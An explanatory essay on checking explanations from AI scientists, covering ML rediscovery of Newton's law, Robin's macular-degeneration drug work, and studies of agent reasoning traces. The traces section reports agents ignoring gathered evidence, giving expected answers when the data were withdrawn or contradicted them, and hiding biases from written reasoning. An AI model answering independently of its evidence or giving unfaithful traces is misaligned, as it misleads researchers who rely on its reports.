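Variation doesn't help if the causes always change together. Over the ice ages, carbon dioxide fell as ice sheets grew, and both changes cooled the planet. If they had kept exactly in step, their columns in H would be proportional, and a record of any length would determine only their combined effect. In real records they don't quite keep in step, but the separate estimates are sensitive to small errors in dating and temperature. Periods with high carbon dioxide and little ice are more useful than another ordinary ice age. However, other conditions, such as the positions of the continents, may also have differed in those periods, which is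 a risk an experiment would avoid.

Candidates that explain the existing data equally well may predict different results for a new instrument, just as they may for a variable that was previously hidden. From the 1960s, an early detector found only about a third of the neutrinos expected from the Sun. Either the models of the Sun's core were wrong, or some neutrinos changed on the way to Earth into types the detector could not register. In the early 2000s, the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada measured all types together. The total matched the solar models, so the neutrinos had changed type.

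Laboratory measurements can fix a constant that observation leaves undetermined. The orbits of a star's planets depend on the gravitational constant G and the star's mass M only through the product GM, so the orbits alone cannot determine M. Measuring the attraction between weights on Earth gives G, and therefore M, assuming G is the same elsewhere. A constraint helps only if it excludes a rival. Conservation of energy, for example, did not single out the oscillator's law. When nothing separates the candidates, a researcher can still report what they have in common. A researcher who doubted that G is universal could report GM for the star, which is enough to predict its planets' orbits.

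## Verify the explanation an AI scientist gives

Readers usually see an AI scientist's discovery after the experiments are over, so they have to judge the explanation from the paper. They can check what the researchers assumed and tested, which rival explanations the tests excluded, and which of the four claims from the first section the evidence supports. Those claims range from predicting similar data up to identifying what determines the response to an intervention.

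### Newton's law from the motions of the planets

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravity from the motions of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained a neural network on 30 years of positions and kept the next three years for checking. The network calculated a force between every pair of bodies, then divided the total force on each body by an adjustable number that served as its mass. PySR searched for a formula that matched the network's forces. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the best score for accuracy and simplicity went to

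F = GM₁M₂/r².

The researchers then replaced the network's forces with this formula and fitted the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from about 9% to 1.6%.

Much of Newton's physics was built into the network. It divided force by mass, which is his second law, and gave the two bodies in each pair equal and opposite forces, which is his third. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have rediscovered the formula without these assumptions and the assumption that gravity works the same way in every direction.

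The product M₁M₂ in the force law follows from the assumed second and third laws, given that a body's acceleration in the solar system does not depend on its own mass. Body 2 then gives body 1 an acceleration g₂(r) that depends only on body 2 and the distance. The second law makes the force M₁g₂(r), and the third law makes it equal to M₂g₁(r). Both can be true for every pair only if g(r)/M is the same function f(r) for all bodies, so the force must be M₁M₂f(r). The function f(r) and the masses still had to come from the data.

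The calculation also explains why some mass estimates were inaccurate. A body's mass affects the orbits only through its pull on other bodies, so the orbits contain almost no information about the mass of a small moon with no close neighbours. The researchers' errors were largest for such bodies.

The data were also cleaner than real observations. They came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that calculates positions from a model of gravity fitted to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements. That model includes general relativity, which changes Mercury's acceleration by roughly one part in ten million. The data therefore did not follow Newton's law exactly, but the test was far too coarse to detect the difference.

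The distances ranged from those between planets and their close moons to that between Neptune and the Sun, a range wide enough to exclude a spring-like force. Among the candidate formulas the researchers ranked, the other short ones predicted the orbits less well than Newton's. But one longer formula predicted them just as well, so Newton's was chosen for its simplicity.

This is good evidence that the formula predicts more data of the same kind, although the last three years were not a completely independent check, because the researchers also used them to decide when to stop training. A harder test would leave out a whole planet and its moons, then predict their motions. We know from three centuries of other evidence that the formula works under new conditions and is very nearly the true law. If the force had been unknown, the researchers would have had only a ranked list of candidates,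 which they recommend testing with further experiments.

### Robin's drug and its proposed mechanism

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Robin, a group of language-model agents, to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible disease mechanisms and chose to work on impaired phagocytosis. Cells beneath the retina normally swallow and digest debris, and they do this less well in patients. Robin then proposed 30 existing drugs that might help. People ran the experiments and gave Robin the data to analyse.

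In the first round, the researchers tested five treatments. One of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. In the second round, they tested ten more drugs. The most effective was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

The main assumption is that a drug that increases phagocytosis in a dish will slow the disease in an eye. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, which they swallow in the eye. The researchers used fluorescent beads instead because they already had them.

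The experiment included a control without the drug, which ruled out the possibility that the cells would have brightened anyway. The size of the effect is less certain. Robin's analysis gave a 7.5-fold increase for ripasudil, while a human analysis gave 1.75-fold. These are rises of 650% and 75% over the starting level, so Robin's estimate is nearly nine times the human one. Ripasudil was also the best of several drugs, and the highest of several noisy measurements is usually an overestimate.

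The beads light up only in the acidic compartments where cells digest what they have swallowed, so a drug could also brighten them by making those compartments more acidic, without increasing uptake. Adding a dye that glows at any acidity would distinguish this effect from increased uptake.

Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on. In treated cells, RNA from the gene ABCA1 was three times as abundant as in untreated cells. ABCA1 makes a pump that removes cholesterol and other fats from cells, and Ghareeb and colleagues present it as a possible new drug target. The preprint's abstract describes this experiment as investigating how ripasudil works, but the researchers treated the cells with Y-27632. Both drugs block ROCK, so the result may well apply to both, but that is an assumption.

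The increase in ABCA1 does not show what the gene does. At least three explanations fit, and two further experiments would separate them:

| Explanation | Give the drug to cells without ABCA1 | Give the drug to cells without beads |
|---|---|---|
| The drug raises ABCA1, which increases uptake | uptake does not increase | ABCA1 rises |
| The drug increases uptake, which raises ABCA1 | uptake increases | ABCA1 does not rise |
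| The drug does both separately | uptake increases | ABCA1 rises |

A drug aimed at ABCA1 would be likely to increase phagocytosis only if the first explanation is correct. It might still help patients under the other two, for instance by clearing fats, but that would need separate evidence.

The experiments therefore support a narrow causal claim, that ROCK inhibitors make these cells light up more when given beads. They do not yet identify the mechanism. The preprint's abstract described ripasudil as part of "a novel treatment" for the disease. The journal version's abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), refers to "promising therapeutic candidates", which is a better description. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026), a post about the journal version, reports that the team also confirmed findings in retinal cells taken directly from human donors. Nature Asia reports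 that the proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### Leukaemia drugs from Google's Co-Scientist

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist appeared in the same issue of the journal as Robin. Nature's *発見を導く経路*, a Japanese summary, explains that the company built it on the language model Gemini 2.0 and used it to look for drugs to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer.

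An AI scientist's hypothesis about a cancer drug often makes two claims, that the drug will kill the cancer cells and that it will do so by blocking a particular protein. Killing leukaemia cells in a dish supports only the first claim, because the drug might act through a different protein or poison cells in general. To test the second claim, a researcher can give the drug to leukaemia cells that lack the protein. If they die at the same dose as cells that have it, the proposed mechanism is wrong. The researcher can also test the drug on healthy cells to check for general toxicity.

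We also can't tell from published successes how often such systems are right, because failed hypotheses are less likely to be published. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but calls the evidence for a full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision "still often anecdotal".

### Why a single confident story is a hazard

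An AI scientist asked for a mechanism will usually give one in fluent prose, even if the evidence fits three. McCormick calls this narrative collapse. People do it too, but language models can do it quickly and on a large scale. Listing several factors does not solve the problem unless the AI scientist also explains which of them are incompatible and what evidence would decide between them. Asking further questions can make things worse, because a model that has committed to one explanation may keep elaborating it.

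McCormick proves a limit on how well any single answer can do. Suppose two mechanisms give the data exactly the same probabilities, but the answer to some question is yes under one and no under the other. Any rule for answering the question from the data then gives the answer yes with the same probability p under both mechanisms. The rule is wrong with probability p if the correct answer is no, and with probability at least 1 − p if it is yes. These add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

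With three mechanisms that give three different answers, the same argument makes the worst-case error at least two thirds.

If the data cannot distinguish two mechanisms, no language model, human expert or vote can tell which is right from those data alone. Robin can run ten separate analyses of a dataset and combine them into a consensus, which is a good way to reduce careless errors. But in that case ten analyses cannot identify the right mechanism either, and their agreement may make the answer look better supported than it is.

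The limit applies to the worst case, which may be unlikely. If earlier research makes one mechanism 99 times as probable as the other, choosing it will be right 99% of the time. The explanation should then make clear that the confidence comes from earlier research, or a reader would credit the new data. A researcher can also avoid the limit by reporting both mechanisms.

### What a reasoning trace can show

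Some AI scientists leave a trace, a written record of their reasoning, actions and results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts today's agents with DENDRAL, a 1960s program that worked out molecular structures. DENDRAL listed candidate structures and eliminated those that did not match the measurements, and anyone could inspect each step.

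They ran agents based on three language models more than 25,000 times, on tasks in eight areas that included molecular simulation and the identification of unknown ions. For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the hypotheses, tests and evidence in the trace and linked the steps that used one another. The researchers then looked for patterns in the links. In 68% of traces, the agent gathered evidence and did not use it. In 26%, it revised a belief after evidence against it. The models differed considerably:

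| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| left some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| revised a belief after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| stated a hypothesis without testing it | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one trace, an agent trying to identify a molecule requested all the structures with the right chemical formula. It received 20, including the correct one. It then ignored the list and guessed other structures one at a time.

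The 68% is the share of traces with at least one piece of unused evidence, and an agent that runs more tests has more chances to leave one unused. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, did worst on that measure even though it revised its beliefs most often. The 26% doesn't measure how often agents accepted a refutation, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right may never meet one. Unresolved contradictions are a more direct sign of ignoring contrary evidence, and they were much less common than unused evidence.

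The method may also overstate how much evidence went unused. The labelling model had instructions to leave out any link it was uncertain about, so evidence that an agent used without mentioning it would count as unused. Experts checked 25 traces and agreed with about 96% of the labels, but checking existing labels is a weak test of whether links are missing. An introductory passage in the paper's appendix also gives very different figures from its table, with only 4% and 1% of traces showing revision for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

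Ríos-García and colleagues also started some agents partway through an earlier run. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. Agents given most of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time. The researchers conclude that agents have trouble abandoning a wrong line of reasoning. That is plausible, but replaying a failed run also repeated its experiments. In the task with unknown ions, those experiments use up a limited sample, so an agent may have had too little left to succeed.

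A trace can show which tests an agent ran, what the results were and whether it tested the hypothesis it reported. A reader who finds no test of the main claim has good reason to reject it for now. But a trace cannot establish why the agent gave its answer. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which language models followed social biases without mentioning them in their written reasoning, and adds that traces are usually too long for people to review.

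Long records of an AI scientist's reasoning would be easier to audit if they were more structured. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating how its beliefs had changed. The paper proposes a protocol that requires the agent to link every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. An agent could still choose an answer first and fill in the record to match.

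Changing the evidence is a better way to find out whether an answer depends on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) did this with agents based on Claude. When it withdrew the data that supported the correct answer, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Some reported that the data did not support an answer but still gave the expected one. When the data pointed to the opposite answer, the agents followed the data in only 61% of runs. In 30%, they kept the original answer and still received credit. The test covered at most 18 tasks on each benchmark, so the percentages are rough.

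An agent may have good reasons to distrust data that contradict established knowledge. But if its answer stays the same whatever the data show, the data are not evidence for that answer. Laboratories can check this themselves by altering the data and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, if someone swaps the labels on Robin's treated and untreated cells, the analysis should report that ripasudil reduces phagocytosis.

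A poor trace does not make a conclusion false either. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) note in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that language models sometimes reach correct answers through incorrect steps. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the knowledge language-model agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". That is a fair reason not to accept a conclusion just because an agent reached it, but independent tests can still justify the conclusion. The evidence that ripasudil brightens the cells comes from the measurements, and would be just as strong if Robin had picked the drug at random.

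### Compare the ways to verify a claim

| Method | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting held-out data | the explanation works for data of that kind | rivals that make the same predictions |
| Derivation from theory | the formula follows from stated principles | whether those principles apply to the system |
| Computer-checked proof | every step of the derivation is valid | whether the premises describe the world |
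| Replication | the result occurs again | errors that occur again with it |
| Intervention | changing one thing changes another in that setting | side effects of the intervention, and other settings |

**Derivation.** Cornelio and colleagues compare two systems that use established theory. AI-Descartes finds formulas first and then checks them against known principles, while AI-Hilbert builds the principles into the search, so it looks only for formulas consistent with both theory and data. Both work only for certain kinds of problem in the physical sciences. A formula that fits the data well but does not follow from the theory is worth investigating, because either the formula is wrong or the theory is incomplete.

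The falling ball shows why a derivation should list its premises. Newton's second law, a constant weight and no air resistance imply dv/dt = g. If the ball also starts from rest, then v² = 2gs, so dv/dt = v²/(2s). Both derivations are valid, but the second equation fails for a thrown ball because it doesn't start from rest, and both equations fail for a feather because air resistance matters.

**Computer-checked proof.** Programs such as Lean check every step of a proof, which makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely. In mathematics this is enough, provided that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A proof of a law of nature also depends on premises about the world, and no proof can establish that those are true. Cornelio and colleagues add that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to start from, since quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are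 not consistent with each other. Zitnik points out that mathematicians can often check a candidate solution almost for free, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Replication is most useful when the second team measures the effect in a different way. The human analysis of Robin's data showed that the size of ripasudil's effect depended on the analyst, but it could not reveal a problem with the beads used in the experiment. A laboratory that repeated the experiment with the same beads could also repeat any error they caused.

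A result that agrees with theory also needs to be replicated. Cornelio and colleagues give the example of the astronomer Walter Adams, who announced in 1924 that he had confirmed general relativity's prediction that gravity reddens light. His measurements and theoretical assumptions were wrong, although later experiments confirmed the effect.

Intervention gives the most direct evidence about a mechanism, but it may change more than the researcher intended. For example, a drug that blocks ROCK may also affect other enzymes. Two different ROCK inhibitors increased phagocytosis, which helps because they are less likely to share the same side effect. Switching off the gene for ROCK would be a further check.

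The right combination of methods depends on the claim. If a formula only has to forecast, testing its predictions under the expected conditions may be enough. A claim about a mechanism needs an intervention or a substitute for one, such as natural variation that distinguishes between the candidate mechanisms.

### Fill in a form for each claimed mechanism

McCormick proposes that researchers attach a "mechanism card" to every mechanistic explanation. The card states the assumptions about the mechanism and the measurements, what these assumptions allow the data to identify, and at least one result that would rule the mechanism out. If several mechanisms survive, the researchers should report them all and mark the conclusions they share. A card for Robin's ABCA1 finding might look like this:

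| Entry | ABCA1 and phagocytosis |
|---|---|
| Question | Do ROCK inhibitors increase phagocytosis by raising ABCA1? |
| Assumptions about the mechanism | Ripasudil acts in the same way as Y-27632. Cells in a dish respond as cells in the eye do. |
| Assumptions about the measurements | Brighter beads mean more uptake. More ABCA1 RNA means more working pumps. |
| What the data identify | ROCK inhibitors make the beads brighter. Y-27632 raises ABCA1 RNA about threefold in cells given beads. |
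| Surviving rivals | Greater uptake raises ABCA1, or the drug affects uptake and ABCA1 separately. |
| Shared conclusion | ROCK inhibitors increase uptake, if brightness measures uptake. |
| Test that would refute the claim | Give the drug to cells without ABCA1. If uptake increases as much as in normal cells, the answer is no. |

The entry on RNA is easy to miss in an ordinary account of the finding. A cell can make more RNA from a gene without making more of the protein, so measuring the pump protein itself would be a simple improvement.

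The refuting test also needs a control. Cells without ABCA1 may be unhealthy and swallow less with or without the drug, so researchers should compare the drug's effect in normal cells with its effect in cells without the gene. If ABCA1 is responsible for the effect, restoring the gene should restore it.

A language model can fill in a card as fluently as it tells a story, and it may list only weak rival explanations, so a reviewer should check that each rival fits the data and that the refuting test would give a different result if at least one of them were true. Even then, the card will omit any rivals that nobody has thought of.

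### Useful science often proceeds without a unique mechanism

Requiring researchers to single out one mechanism would stop a lot of valuable work. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. If a clinical trial shows that ripasudil preserves sight, patients will benefit whether or not ABCA1 is involved.

McCormick accepts this objection. Evidence that falls short of identifying a mechanism can still rule out some explanations, set limits on the size of an effect and justify acting provisionally. The stricter standard applies only to someone who claims to have discovered a mechanism that will hold under intervention. McCormick asks that person either to show what identifies the mechanism or to report the other mechanisms that the evidence has not ruled out.

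Choosing among the surviving mechanisms matters in practice only if they would lead to different decisions. All three explanations of the ABCA1 result predict that ripasudil increases phagocytosis, so a team planning further tests of ripasudil does not need to choose among them. A company considering a new drug to raise ABCA1 does need to choose, because under two of the three explanations the drug would probably not increase phagocytosis. Testing cells without the gene would cost far less than developing the drug.

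The more new conditions differ from the tested ones, the more important it is to know the mechanism. Aspirin's early users had direct evidence that it relieved pain in people. The evidence that ripasudil affects phagocytosis comes from cells in a dish, so predicting that it will slow a disease that develops over years in a living eye depends on having the right mechanism. A clinical trial could show that the drug works without explaining why. Until there is one, the case for the treatment depends on the evidence for each step between the cells and the patient.
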